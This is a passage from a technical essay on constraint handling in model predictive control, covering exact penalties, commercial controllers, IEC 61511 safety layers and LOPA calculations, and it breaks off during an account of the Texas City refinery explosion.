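and the answer is $y=8+2/(1+\rho)$. A weight of 9 gives 8.2 and a weight of 99 gives 8.02. No finite weight gives exactly 8, because the penalty has zero slope at the limit. The first small step over the limit costs almost nothing, while it brings the output closer to its target.

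A linear penalty, $\rho\max(0,\,y-8)$, has slope $\rho$ as soon as $y$ exceeds 8. At $y=8$, raising $y$ improves the objective at a rate of 4 per unit. If $\rho$ is 3, the improvement at first outweighs the penalty, and the output ends up at 8.5. If $\rho$ is above 4, the output stays at exactly 8.

The 4 in this example is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best objective value would improve if the limit were relaxed. Raising the limit from 8 to 8.01 would lower the objective from 4 to about 3.96.

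The same rule holds for a quadratic program with many limits. Wu and Braatz take the theorem from a textbook by Fletcher. Suppose that the hard-constrained problem has an optimal solution and that $\zeta^*$ is the vector of its multipliers. If

$$\rho>\max_i\,\zeta_i^*$$

then adding $\rho$ times the sum of all violations to the objective, and dropping the hard limits, gives the same solution. Control theorists call such a penalty exact. A derivation by Wu and Braatz shows why it works. Softening a limit with a linear penalty is equivalent to capping its multiplier at the penalty's weight, and a cap higher than the multiplier needs to go makes no difference.

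In the example, a quadratic penalty leaves the output at 8.2 permanently, not just for a few minutes after an upset. An engineer could compensate by entering a limit of 7.78 instead of 8, but the right correction changes whenever the target does.

### Why the right weight is hard to know

Finding the multiplier requires solving the hard-constrained problem, and the multiplier changes with the plant's state and targets. If the target in the example moves from 10 to 12, the multiplier doubles to 8, and a linear weight of 5 is no longer enough.

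| Penalty | Weight | Output with target 10 | Output with target 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 9 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Quadratic | 99 | 8.02 | 8.04 |
| Linear | 3 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Linear | 5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Linear | 9 | 8 | 8 |

A linear penalty that is too small can do much worse than a quadratic one, which is a good reason to use both. With a linear weight of 5 and a quadratic weight of 9, the output is exactly 8 for the target of 10 and 8.15 for the target of 12.

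The guarantee requires the weight to exceed the multipliers at every state from which the hard-constrained problem has a solution. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, proposed a way to calculate how large the weight must be. According to Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, Kerrigan and Maciejowski themselves judged the method computationally intensive, because it requires listing every combination of limits that might be active together. Forty limits have about a trillion combinations, although many could never occur. Wu and Braatz also find the method complicated, and suggest tuning the weight by hand like any other. That is practical, but it doesn't show that the weight is large enough.

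*An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* uses an example to show that a large linear penalty term can do harm, although too small a term may lose exactness. When the plant cannot keep within a limit, a very large weight also makes the controller neglect everything else to reduce the violation slightly.

Falsone and colleagues remove the weight for controllers that calculate and store their response to every state in advance. They prove that, as the weight grows, the response settles into a fixed rule that first minimises the total violation and then optimises the ordinary objective among the plans that achieve that minimum. Wherever the hard-constrained problem has a solution, the rule gives an optimal one. The designer can construct this rule directly, without guessing how large a weight is enough.

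### When keeping the limit destabilises the plant

Even when a hard limit can be kept, keeping it is sometimes a mistake, especially if the output first moves the wrong way. The water level in a boiler drum, for example, can drop at first when cold water enters, because steam bubbles in the drum shrink. A made-up plant of this kind is

$$y(k+1)=3u(k-1)-u(k)+d$$

Raising the input by one lowers the output by one at the next step, but from the step after that the output stays two higher than it was before the change. Suppose the output may not exceed 1, the input may not exceed 5, and the plant is at its output limit with an input of 0.5. A constant disturbance $d=0.1$ then begins.

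The lasting remedy is to lower the input to 0.45, but this first raises the output to 1.15, above the hard limit of 1. To keep the next output at 1, the controller has to raise the input to 0.6 instead. That makes the following output worse, so the controller has to raise the input again, to 0.9, then 1.8, then 4.5. For four steps the output is exactly at its limit, and an operator watching only the output would see nothing wrong. At the fifth step the controller needs an input of 12.6 but can deliver only 5, and the output jumps to 8.6.

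In *Robust Stability of SISO Quadratic Dynamic Matrix Control with Hard Output Constraints*, Zafiriou and Marchal (1991) found that output limits could make Shell's QDMC algorithm unstable even when it was stable without them. The limits make the controller nonlinear, even though the plant and the model are linear, so they warn against using tuning rules developed for the unconstrained case. *Robust Model Predictive Control of Processes with Hard Constraints* derives conditions for stability and applies them to simulations of part of a standard Shell test problem. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* recommends softening performance limits for this reason, and says engineers usually find the right degree of softening by trial and error.

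A soft limit permits the brief rise to 1.15, but an exact penalty may still prevent the controller from choosing it. With a four-step horizon, the inputs 0.6, 0.9, 1.8 and 4.5 break no limit within the controller's predictions. If the penalty is exact, the controller picks a plan that keeps the limit for those four steps, and every such plan begins by raising the input. The exact penalty therefore reproduces the hard-constrained answer, even when that answer is bad. With five or more steps, no plan keeps the limit throughout, and the controller must trade off a small violation now against a larger one later.

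Garcia and Morshedi do not apply limits at the earliest predicted steps, which also leaves the controller free to lower the input. In *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights*, Hovd and Braatz (2004) instead vary the penalty's weight over the horizon, and report better control of plants whose outputs first move the wrong way.

### A short large violation or a long small one

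The same plant can return to its limit in more than one way. If the controller lowers the input straight to 0.45, the output exceeds the limit by 0.15 for one step. If it lowers the input to 0.49, then 0.46, then 0.45, the output exceeds the limit by 0.11, 0.11 and 0.03 in successive steps. The slower route has a lower peak but takes three times as long.

The choice between the two routes depends on the form of the penalty. A penalty on the largest violation favours the slow route, while a penalty on the sum of the violations favours the quick one, at 0.15 against 0.25. A penalty on the sum of squares also favours the quick route, but narrowly, at 0.0225 against 0.0251. According to Falsone and colleagues, the earliest soft-constrained controllers penalised the largest violation. Afonso and Galvão report that Scokaert and Rawlings proposed in 1999 to penalise the sum of squares instead, to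 shorten the violation.

Mathematics alone cannot determine whether it is better to penalize the duration of a constraint violation or its peak. Duration matters a great deal for a furnace tube that loses a little of its life with every overheated minute, but the peak matters far more for a vessel that might burst. An engineer who chooses a penalty function is therefore assuming something about how damage accumulates, even if they choose it for convenience.

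Another method directly minimizes how long the outputs stay outside their limits. The controller first tries to enforce every limit. If it finds no plan, it removes the output limits, solves the problem again, and checks when the predicted outputs return within range. It then enforces the limits from earlier and earlier, one step at a time, until no plan exists. The last plan it found breaks the limits for the fewest steps.

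Afonso and Galvão compared the minimal-time method with a soft constraint in a simulation of an object moving without friction. The object started 1.5 units from its target, outside its limit of 0.5, and could accelerate by at most 0.01 per step. The minimal-time method brought it back within its limits sooner, but in its basic form the method doesn't penalize how far the outputs stray in the meantime. Scokaert and Rawlings reduced this problem by choosing the plan with the lowest peak among the quickest ones. Falsone and colleagues point out that a tiny change in the plant's state can also make the input jump, which makes stability harder to prove.

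### Ranked constraints

When a controller has several soft limits, the weights also determine which one it violates. Suppose a column has a temperature limit that protects the equipment and an impurity limit that protects the product. To bring the temperature down the last degree to its limit, the controller would have to put the impurity 12 units over its limit. If the weights are 10 per degree and 1 per unit of impurity, the controller leaves the temperature one degree too high, because the penalty for that is 10 rather than 12. The engineer who chose those weights may well have intended the temperature limit to always take priority.

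Ranked constraints make such an order explicit. The controller first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important limits, ignoring the others. It then holds that violation fixed while minimizing violations at the next rank. In the column, it keeps the temperature limit and accepts 12 units of impurity. It would also accept 12,000 units to avoid exceeding the temperature limit by a hundredth of a degree. Ranking therefore suits limits that differ in kind but works badly for two limits of similar importance.

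Solving a separate problem for each rank takes time. Afonso and Galvão describe a 2001 scheme by Vada and colleagues that calculates weights in advance so that a single linear program relaxes the limits in the right order.

Something like a ranking is also necessary when a solver softens every limit, including those on inputs, as Wu and Braatz's does. If every limit had the same weight, the solver could keep a temperature within its limit by returning a valve opening of 110 per cent. Wu and Braatz therefore put larger weights on the input limits.

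When an operator requests a setpoint that no plan can reach within the horizon, the controller can leave the limits unchanged and aim for an intermediate setpoint, which it moves gradually towards the requested one. This avoids unnecessary violations, but it does not help when a disturbance has pushed an output so far outside its limits that no permitted input can bring it back by the next step.

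### The stability proof and the promise that remains

Softening the constraints can also invalidate the stability proof based on the shifted plan. If every plan must still end in a terminal set where all the limits hold, the proof still holds, but there may again be no feasible plan. Zeilinger and colleagues give two reasons why the proof fails if the terminal set is softened too. The predicted final state may lie where the terminal law would need more input than the actuators can deliver. Even where the inputs suffice, the penalty for continuing violations may keep the total objective value from falling at each step.

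They compromise by using a larger terminal set that stays within the input limits but may exceed the output limits. They prove that the resulting controller is stable even for plants that are unstable on their own. For the made-up reactor, whose operating limit is 1.5, such a set could extend to 2.

*A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) softens the usual requirement that a tube controller start its nominal plan within a fixed distance of the measured state. It penalizes the distance instead, so the controller can still find a plan after a disturbance of any size. For plants that are stable without control, the paper proves stability and a bound on the cumulative violation.

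A designer can also combine soft limits with a tube, as Zeilinger and colleagues do. The tightened limits then cover disturbances up to a chosen size, and the controller uses the slacks for larger ones.

Soft limits alone give a weaker guarantee than hard ones. If the penalty for breaking them is exact, the planned outputs stay within the limits whenever the model predicts that some plan with permitted inputs would keep them there over the prediction horizon. When no such plan exists, the controller breaks the limits by as little as its penalty and inputs allow.

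## What commercial controllers enforce

Most commercial controllers enforce hard limits on inputs but treat output limits as soft, though a few offer hard output limits as an option. At the end of the 1990s, Qin and Badgwell found no product that made full use of the stability theory, let alone the robust theory. Later publications suggest that this had changed only in part by 2015. Refineries have therefore mostly run without guaranteed hard limits on the temperatures and pressures that people worry about.

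### What the vendors reported

Qin and Badgwell began collecting data in mid-1999. They sent a written questionnaire to eight vendors and supplemented the answers with product literature, published papers and conversations with the vendors' staff. They approached only companies with documented successes, and some of those declined or answered too late. They asked the vendors only for non-proprietary information, according to the survey's slides, *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002).

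The survey therefore describes the products largely as their vendors did. This bias makes it easier to believe that the products lacked guarantees, since a vendor with a proof would have had good reason to mention it.

The total of more than 4,600 applications consists of 4,542 with linear models and 93 with nonlinear ones. It excludes projects that ExxonMobil and DuPont carried out themselves under licence, and a car engine controller might count only once even if the manufacturer sold thousands of copies. Vendors gave no industry for 1,601 of the linear applications. Refining accounts for 67 per cent of the remaining linear applications, and refining and petrochemicals together account for 86 per cent.

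The total had roughly doubled in about four years, so companies found the method worth paying for. But the survey has no figures on how often outputs went past their limits, so it is no basis for judging how well the controllers enforced those limits.

### Hard limits on setpoints

All ten control products let the engineer set hard maximum, minimum and rate-of-change limits for every input. Some used shortcuts to enforce them. When DMC-plus, Aspen Technology's successor to Cutler's DMC, predicted that an input would pass its limit, it fixed that input at the limit and recalculated the others. PFC, from the French firm Adersa, ignored the limits during its calculation and then clipped any input that exceeded them. Both shortcuts keep the inputs within their limits, but neither generally gives the best plan.

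This guarantee is real but modest, because the inputs are usually setpoints for PID loops. If the controller sets a flow of 80 units, a PID loop opens the valve to reach that flow, but the valve may be fully open before the flow reaches 80. The loop then no longer controls the flow, and the MPC model becomes wrong because it assumes that the loop does.

Engineers therefore often add the valve's position to the MPC controller as another output, with a range to stay in. In *MPC* (2009), Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou explained that the disturbances, the tuning of the PID loop and the valve's nonlinearity determine how close to fully open this range can extend. If the valve is at its limit more than a quarter of the time, they suggest having the MPC controller move it directly. The controller can then enforce the valve's limit strictly, but the plant loses the PID loop's fast correction. So commercial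 controllers often treat even a valve's physical range, the textbook example of a hard limit, as a limit on an output.

### Soft limits on outputs

According to Qin and Badgwell, the most important objective of an MPC controller is to prevent violations of input and output limits. The products pursued this objective differently for the path the plant follows and for the steady state where it should settle.

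| Product | Vendor | Output limits along the path | Output limits at the steady-state target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC-plus | Aspen Technology | Approximated with a setpoint | Hard or soft, ranked |
| RMPCT | Honeywell | Soft | Hard |
| HIECON | Adersa | Soft, or hard and ranked | None listed |
| PFC | Adersa | Soft, or hard and ranked | Hard |
| Connoisseur | Invensys | Soft, ranked | Hard |
| SMOC | Shell Global Solutions | Soft | Soft |
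| Aspen Target | Aspen Technology | Soft, with an exact penalty | Hard |
| MVC | Continental Controls | Soft | Soft |
| NOVA-NLC | DOT Products | Soft or hard | No separate calculation |
| Process Perfecter | Pavilion Technologies | Soft | Hard or soft |

A hard limit on the steady-state target applies only to the point where the controller plans for the process to settle. If a temperature may not exceed 500 degrees, RMPCT would not set a final target of 505, but its plan could pass through 505 on the way to 498. Even this limited requirement can leave the controller without a solution, because a large disturbance may put every permitted steady state out of reach.

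Along the path, DMC-plus treated an output limit as one more target in the optimisation, with a changing weight, instead of using slack variables. It put a setpoint at the limit and penalised deviations on both sides, but the weight became significant only when the output came close. When the controller predicted a violation, it raised the weight sharply to bring the output back to the limit. Once the output was inside again, the controller returned to its ordinary target.

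Most of the products with soft limits penalised the square of the violation. The survey lists an exact penalty only for Aspen Target.

Output limits were stricter in an earlier generation of controllers. Shell's QDMC could treat them as hard limits, but a disturbance could then leave it without a plan that met them. Soft limits solved this, although Qin and Badgwell point out that a controller with a single weighted objective may violate all of them a little, including some that should never be violated. In the late 1980s, engineers at Adersa, the vendor Setpoint and Shell's French branch responded with new versions of MPC. Adersa's and Setpoint's versions could rank hard limits and drop the less important ones when the controller could not meet them all.

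HIECON, PFC and NOVA-NLC still offered hard output limits along the path in 1999, but Qin and Badgwell warn engineers to use them carefully. An example that Nikolaou takes from Zafiriou shows why. The controller's model omits a short delay in the plant's response, and the output has a hard limit of 1 in either direction. The output returns to its setpoint after a disturbance of 1.70 or less but oscillates more and more widely after one of 1.75 or more, so tests with disturbances up to 1.7 would not reveal the instability. Without the output limit, the same controller is stable for disturbances of any size.

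### A controller that switches itself off

DMC-plus came closest to satisfying the theory. Its main calculation penalised the difference between the last planned value of each input and that input's steady-state target. If the penalty is large enough and the plant is stable on its own, this works approximately like a terminal constraint, because a stable plant whose inputs are held at their targets will eventually reach the right outputs. DMC-plus also switched itself off if the plan still ended far from the steady-state targets.

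Qin and Badgwell conclude that this arrangement in effect gave DMC-plus nominal stability, meaning stability when the model is exact. But they also write in the same paper that the commercial linear algorithms are not nominally stabilising, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. A fair reading is that DMC-plus approximately met the theorem's condition in practice for stable plants, but no vendor had designed a product to satisfy the theorem in general. The stated purpose of the final penalty was to bring the plant to its best steady state, so stability may have been a by-product.

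Convergence also says nothing about limits. A plan can end exactly at its steady-state target after taking a temperature well past its maximum.

DMC-plus switched off in two other situations. It did so when it lost a measurement that the engineer had marked as critical, as did RMPCT. It also displayed a warning and switched off when it could not find inputs that would eventually hold steady a quantity such as the level in a tank, which keeps rising for as long as more liquid flows in than out.

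When a noncritical measurement was missing, both products kept running and used the model's prediction instead. The controller then had no feedback for that output and applied any limit on it to the predicted value. If the output was a temperature, for example, and it rose for a reason the model did not include, the controller would not react.

Switching off the MPC controller is a sensible response to a failed check, and a verifier for an AI system would need a similar response. Switching off works in a refinery because the PID loops keep running and an operator is present. Darby and colleagues note that modern control systems can also change to a different arrangement of loops when the controller stops.

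### Simulation in place of proof

Without a theorem, engineers relied on simulations that pushed the controller into the plant's main limits. Qin and Badgwell say that tuning the controller to be stable can be difficult even with a perfect model, because it behaves differently for each combination of limits active at once. Aspen Technology's olefins controller had 283 inputs, and each could be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which alone gives about $10^{135}$ combinations. Most would never occur, but nobody could list in advance the ones that would.

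Tests on the running plant cover even fewer combinations of limits. Commissioning usually takes two or three weeks, according to Darby and colleagues, and some combinations appear only at certain times of year. For example, an air-cooled condenser can remove less heat on a hot day, so a controller that starts up in spring may not encounter its summer limits for months. Darby and colleagues therefore advise the operating company to keep someone on staff who can work out why the controller is behaving oddly.

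Every product also let engineers make the controller more cautious, but Qin and Badgwell complain that nobody could say clearly how much robustness a given loss of performance would provide. The exception was Honeywell's RMPCT, which used worst-case tuning. Even there, the user's estimate of model error affected the tuning of a controller whose path limits were soft, which falls far short of proving that an output will stay within its limit for every allowed error.

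Qin and Badgwell expected robust methods to reach the market eventually, including the matrix-inequality method of Kothare, Balakrishnan and Morari. They predicted that guarantees would cut the time engineers spent on tuning and testing.

### After 1999

One part of stability theory did spread to commercial controllers. Darby and colleagues wrote in 2009 that most MPC controllers forced the planned moves to agree with the steady-state target. They describe this as equivalent to a terminal constraint and say it provides both nominal and robust stability. If they are right, the 1999 survey is out of date on this point and is not good evidence that current products ignore stability theory.

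An end condition does not guarantee robust stability by itself, however. Nikolaou describes a 1995 study by Vuthandam and colleagues of a simulated column that separates heavy oil, with two inputs, two outputs and an uncertain model. With no end condition and penalties of about 0.1 on abrupt moves, the controller was unstable. With an end condition and penalties of 0.06 to 0.07, it was still unstable, though the swings were much smaller. They could prove robust stability with the end condition and penalties between 10.8 and 11.9, roughly a hundred times those in the first test. Penalties that large make the controller far more sluggish, and the three tests don't show how much of that sluggishness was necessary for stability and how much only for the proof. Nikolaou says that conditions of this kind are conservative, especially when the model is very uncertain.

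The robust stability that Darby and colleagues mention also concerns whether the plant settles. It does not guarantee that outputs stay within limits on the way, and their paper describes no commercial product that offers this guarantee. They say they deliberately avoided worst-case methods because these tend to be overly cautious in the average case.

Later reviews mostly discuss other problems. Darby and Nikolaou (2012) still call linear MPC the technology of choice for plants with several interacting variables and limits, but they stress that a successful project depends on many things, including the lower-level control loops. Forbes and colleagues (2015) wrote that many industries needed controllers that a small staff with uneven expertise could install and maintain, and not necessarily better algorithms. Robust MPC was still largely unavailable to practitioners at that point, sixteen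 years after Qin and Badgwell started their survey.

*Advanced Process Control for the Process Industry*, an undated marketing page from the vendor Yokogawa, calls MPC "robust" because it can handle disturbances. Almost any working controller can handle some disturbances, so a buyer would have to ask which ones the claim covers and whether the output limits are hard.

It is therefore uncertain what the products on sale in 2026 guarantee. A vendor may have added robust output limits since Forbes and colleagues wrote their review, and neither the review nor a marketing page could rule that out. But a recent addition would not show that industry has relied on such guarantees for decades, and the evidence up to 2015 suggests it had not.

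### Did the plants need the theory?

One explanation is that the theorems solve a problem that most of these plants do not have. Qin and Badgwell report that practitioners did not regard stability as a serious problem and instead wanted to know which variables to control, when a model was good enough to stop testing the plant, and how to find out why a controller was performing badly. In a report on the process industries, the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) says that funding for process control research fell, especially in the United States, because the research had addressed industry's concerns so successfully.

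A small change to the made-up reactor shows how much easier a stable plant is. Suppose that a deviation from the target temperature shrinks by a fifth at each step instead of growing by half:

$$x(k+1)=0.8\,x(k)+u(k)+w(k),\qquad |u(k)|\le1,\qquad |x(k)|\le4$$

If the temperature is at its limit of 4 and the disturbance is 0.1, the next temperature is 3.3 even with no extra cooling. The controller can keep the reactor within its limits from any state that starts within them, so it needs neither a terminal set nor a horizon longer than one step. With full cooling, it can do this for disturbances of up to 1.8. No controller could guarantee keeping the unstable reactor within its limits once disturbances exceeded two thirds.

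Many refinery units resemble this stable version once their PID loops are running. For such plants, Nikolaou explains, practitioners had traditionally met two of the stability proof's main assumptions without having heard of the proof, just by choosing a long horizon and planning only a few moves at its beginning.

The plants are also slow, and engineers can give each one individual attention. Di Cairano (2012), in *An Industry Perspective on MPC in Large Volumes Applications*, contrasts this with car making and factory automation, where systems are faster and a company installs the same controller in many units. An engineer can spend weeks tuning the controller of one olefins plant, but not the controller of every car.

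This explains fairly well why vendors felt little pressure to prove stability, but it doesn't explain the soft output limits. The made-up plant whose output first moved the wrong way was stable on its own, yet a hard output limit drove its inputs up until the output jumped to 8.6. Being relaxed about stability didn't commit practitioners to claiming that outputs always stayed within their limits.

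Nor were commercial controllers free of instability. Darby and colleagues locate the worst trouble in the calculation of steady-state targets, especially when two outputs respond to the inputs in nearly the same way. Suppose the model of such a plant is

$$y_1=u_1+u_2,\qquad y_2=u_1+1.05\,u_2$$

To raise $y_2$ by one unit and leave $y_1$ alone, the controller lowers $u_1$ by 20 and raises $u_2$ by 20. If the true coefficient is 0.95 instead of 1.05, a difference of about a tenth, $y_2$ falls by one unit. The error is now two units, so the controller makes a correction twice as large, which lowers $y_2$ by two more. The error doubles with each correction until the inputs reach their limits. A terminal constraint would not help, because it would make every plan end at a target calculated from the same wrong coefficient.

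Academic work on robustness had mostly left out the target calculation. Qin and Badgwell say that most published robust methods dealt only with the path to the target and would not work for even a simple change of setpoint. Operators who change setpoints every day therefore had good reason not to buy them. Kassmann, Badgwell and Hawkins proposed a robust way to calculate the targets in 2000. In 2009, Darby and colleagues still considered it an open question how well the method would handle outputs that respond almost alike.

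### What a guarantee would have cost

The other explanation is that guarantees would have taken too much engineering work or sacrificed too much production. Even without guarantees, Darby and colleagues say, plant testing and model fitting often take more than half of a project's time, and 50 to 70 per cent of the commissioning effort goes into further work on the models. For a robust controller, engineers would also have to establish a reliable bound on each model's error, and do so again after every significant change to the plant.

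But modelling effort cannot be the whole reason, because most modelling packages in 1999 already estimated the uncertainty of their models. Those estimates were statistical and may not have been good enough for a worst-case proof. Vendors could still have used them as a starting point for robust control, but only Honeywell used them at all.

Lost production was probably the greater obstacle. Refineries bought predictive control to operate near their limits, and a robust guarantee keeps the plant away from those limits. In the earlier furnace example, a better controller let the operator raise the setpoint from 1,575 to 1,597 degrees, three degrees below the limit. If a guarantee required a margin of ten degrees, the setpoint would be 1,590 and the plant would lose about a third of the gain. It would lose this every day to prevent violations that might happen a few times a year and often result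 only in some off-specification product.

The order in which vendors adopted the theory also suggests that they considered how much each part would restrict the plant's operation. Requiring a plan to end at its steady-state target restricts operation little when the horizon is long and the plant is stable, and most controllers did this by 2009. Robust limits on outputs narrow the operating range, and they were still largely unavailable in 2015. Lack of need alone doesn't easily explain this order, because practitioners had not been worried about stability, the problem that the steady-state requirement addressed. Adopting that requirement makes more sense if it also brought the plant reliably to its most profitable steady state.

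So the two explanations seem to apply to different guarantees. Stable, slow plants had little need for a stability proof. They would have benefited from a guarantee that their outputs would stay within limits, but for most of those limits the guarantee would have cost more than the violations did.

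## Why plants keep a separate safety system

Refineries can tolerate soft output limits because other equipment acts when an output goes far past its limit. Engineers surround a hazardous process with several layers of protection, each of which has to work when the earlier ones fail. MPC belongs to the innermost layer and adds little or nothing to the plant's calculated safety.

### From control loops to emergency plans

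Suppose a reactor starts to lose cooling. The basic control loops respond first by opening the cooling valve further, and the MPC controller may also lower the feed rate. If the temperature keeps rising, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator can cut the feed by hand.

If that fails too, the safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves with a simple job. When the temperature passes a fixed value, the system closes the feed valve and keeps it closed, which engineers call a trip.

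The next layer works without electronics. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel forces it open. Whatever escapes goes to a catch tank or to a flare, which burns it. Walls around the unit contain spills. The last layers are the emergency plans of the plant and of the surrounding community.

IEC 61511 is the process industries' standard for safety instrumented systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the first edition, from 2003, and BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the British version of a later edition. The first edition's diagram of protection layers puts the basic control system and routine monitoring in the innermost layer. The diagram has no separate layer for MPC, which works through the basic control system's sensors and valves.

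### Operating limits and trip limits

An MPC controller is designed to keep the plant within operating limits that its staff choose. The safety system shuts the plant down if it crosses a separate set of limits, called trip limits. There must be a margin between a trip limit and the point where damage begins, because a shutdown takes time to take effect. There should also be a margin between the operating limit and the trip limit, to avoid unnecessary shutdowns and the production they lose.

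The made-up reactor shows how large these margins might be. Suppose that the vessel fails if the temperature goes more than 4 units above target, and that the safety system needs one control step to stop the reaction. If the cooling valve is stuck at its usual setting and the disturbance is at its worst, a temperature of 2.6 becomes

$$1.5\times2.6+0.1=4$$

so the trip limit can't be higher than 2.6. But a faulty controller might also be heating the reactor at full power, which adds another unit. The trip limit then has to be 1.93 or lower.

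A cautious engineer would set the trip at 1.93, since the safety system exists partly to handle controller failures. That leaves room for ordinary overshoots above the operating limit of 1.5. The controller can hold the reactor from 1.8 even under the worst disturbance, so a trip at 1.93 would seldom interrupt a recovery. A trip at 1.6 would shut the plant down during upsets that the controller could have handled.

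This calculation also uses a model of the reactor, but covers only one step and assumes the worst possible input. It doesn't depend on the controller's predictions or on whether the controller's optimisation problem has a solution.

### Integrity levels and testing

IEC 61511 grades each safety function by how likely it is to fail when needed. It defines four safety integrity levels for functions that seldom have to act.

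| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. Level 4 is rare in the process industries. Under the standard, designers should avoid it where they reasonably can, because that level of performance is hard to achieve and maintain. They should first consider making the process itself safer or adding another layer of protection.

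A trip does nothing until an emergency, so it can be broken for months before anyone notices. Technicians therefore test it at fixed intervals. If dangerous faults occur at a rate $\lambda$, and every test finds them, a fault lasts on average for half of the test interval $T$. The probability that the trip is broken when the plant needs it is then roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If a safety trip develops a dangerous fault once in 50 years and technicians test it every year, it fails about one time in 100 when it is needed. Testing it every six months reduces that to about one time in 200.

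The formula covers random breakdowns that a test would reveal, but not systematic causes of failure such as a wrong calibration or a design mistake. According to the standard, engineers can assess many of these systematic causes only qualitatively.

### How little the control system may claim

Under IEC 61511, a company can only claim a risk reduction below a factor of 10 for an ordinary control system, unless it builds the system to the standard's requirements. That is less than it can claim for the weakest level 1 trip. Its analysis also may not assume that the control system causes dangerous failures less often than $10^{-5}$ times per hour, or about once in 11 years.

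The consultancy Kenexis discusses the same ceiling of 10 and a further limit of two items per accident scenario. It also warns that a hot standby, a spare controller that takes over if the first one breaks, is not redundancy. The spare typically runs the same program on the same measurements, so it would repeat most of the first controller's mistakes.

An MPC controller has an even weaker case than a single control loop for credit as an independent protection layer. Purdue University lists four requirements for such a layer. It must be designed for the specific hazard, be independent of the cause and of the other layers, reduce the risk at least tenfold, and be auditable. MPC usually optimises for profit subject to dozens of limits, using the same instruments as the basic loops. Technicians can test a high-temperature trip each year by simulating a high temperature, but they have no comparable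 test for an optimiser whose response depends on every other variable and on which limits are active.

MPC may still prevent accidents by keeping a plant steady, or cause more trips by running it closer to its limits. Under the once-in-11-years rule, a company can't use a good record of steady control to claim that its control system almost never causes an upset.

### One accident in 100,000 years

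Engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will happen. Several companies developed the method internally and published papers about it in 1997, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026). The basic calculation multiplies the frequency of an upset by each layer's probability of failure.

Suppose that a control loop fails dangerously once in ten years, which is the typical figure that Purdue University gives. The trip is at the weak end of level 2, so it fails once in 100 demands. For a relief valve, a textbook table from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, also uses a failure probability of 0.01. The accident frequency is

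$$0.1\times0.01\times0.01=0.00001\ \text{per year}$$

or once in 100,000 years.

That result is only as accurate as its inputs. Published failure probabilities for relief valves range from 0.1 to 0.00001, according to the AIChE table. If the true value were 0.1, the accident would happen once in 10,000 years.

No term in the product depends on the MPC controller, so the result is the same whether its output limits are soft or it has been proved recursively feasible. If the upset began outside the control system, for example with a pump failure, the company might count an independent control loop as an extra layer. At the table's screening value of 0.1, that would make the estimated accident frequency ten times lower. But the credit would be for the loop's response to the pump failure, not for the optimiser above it.

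A plant's numerical safety claim rests on simple, independent devices and their tested failure rates. This is a good precedent for putting an independent safeguard around a complicated controller, but a poor one for trusting the controller because of a theorem about its plans.

### What a shared sensor does to the product

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to assess whether one cause could disable several layers, and to consider how separate and how different the layers are. One of its examples is whether the deposits that plug a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors.

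The standard allows some sharing between the control and safety systems, but the control system must be separate enough not to compromise the safety functions. Any shared hardware or software that could affect those functions must meet the safety system's requirements. The two systems may share a device if designers can show that a control system failure would leave the safety function intact.

*Implementing LOPA Recommendations Into Design of Instrumented Protective Systems* points out that an alarm, a trip and a control loop may all need the same measurement, which makes it tempting to share a sensor. If the trip in the calculation used the control loop's sensor, and that sensor gave a falsely low temperature, the loop would add heat and the trip would do nothing. For upsets that start this way, the trip's failure probability would be 1 instead of 0.01.

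The table gives the average time between accidents for different shares of upsets that start with the common sensor. The total upset rate stays at one every ten years, and the relief valve still fails once in 100 demands.

| Upsets caused by the shared sensor | Trip otherwise fails 1 in 100 | Trip otherwise fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 years | 91,000 years |
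| 1 in 10 | 9,200 years | 9,900 years |
| All | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |

With the level 2 trip, accidents become twice as frequent if the sensor causes just one upset in a hundred. If it causes one in ten, making the rest of the trip ten times more reliable barely reduces accidents.

Separate devices can also fail together. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that are "almost" independent but share compressed air, electricity or cooling water. Engineers often represent such failures with a beta factor, the fraction of failures that affect both devices. *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* applies beta factors to a control loop and a trip that share parts. If two devices each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. With a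 beta factor of 5 per cent, this happens about six times as often.

People can also introduce the same fault into both systems. Separate control and safety systems often come from different vendors and design teams, which the 61508 Association (2023) believes gives some assurance against common faults. When one vendor supplies both, the same team may design, modify and maintain them, so the company needs separate procedures and documents to keep them independent.

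### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes how a 170-foot distillation tower overflowed during a restart.

A transmitter measured the liquid level over a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It sent its reading to the control room, to a high-level alarm and to the automatic controller for the outlet valve. The startup procedure required that valve to be under automatic control, but an operator closed it after a misunderstanding about where the liquid should go. The crew then pumped liquid in for more than three hours while none came out.

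| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 pm | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
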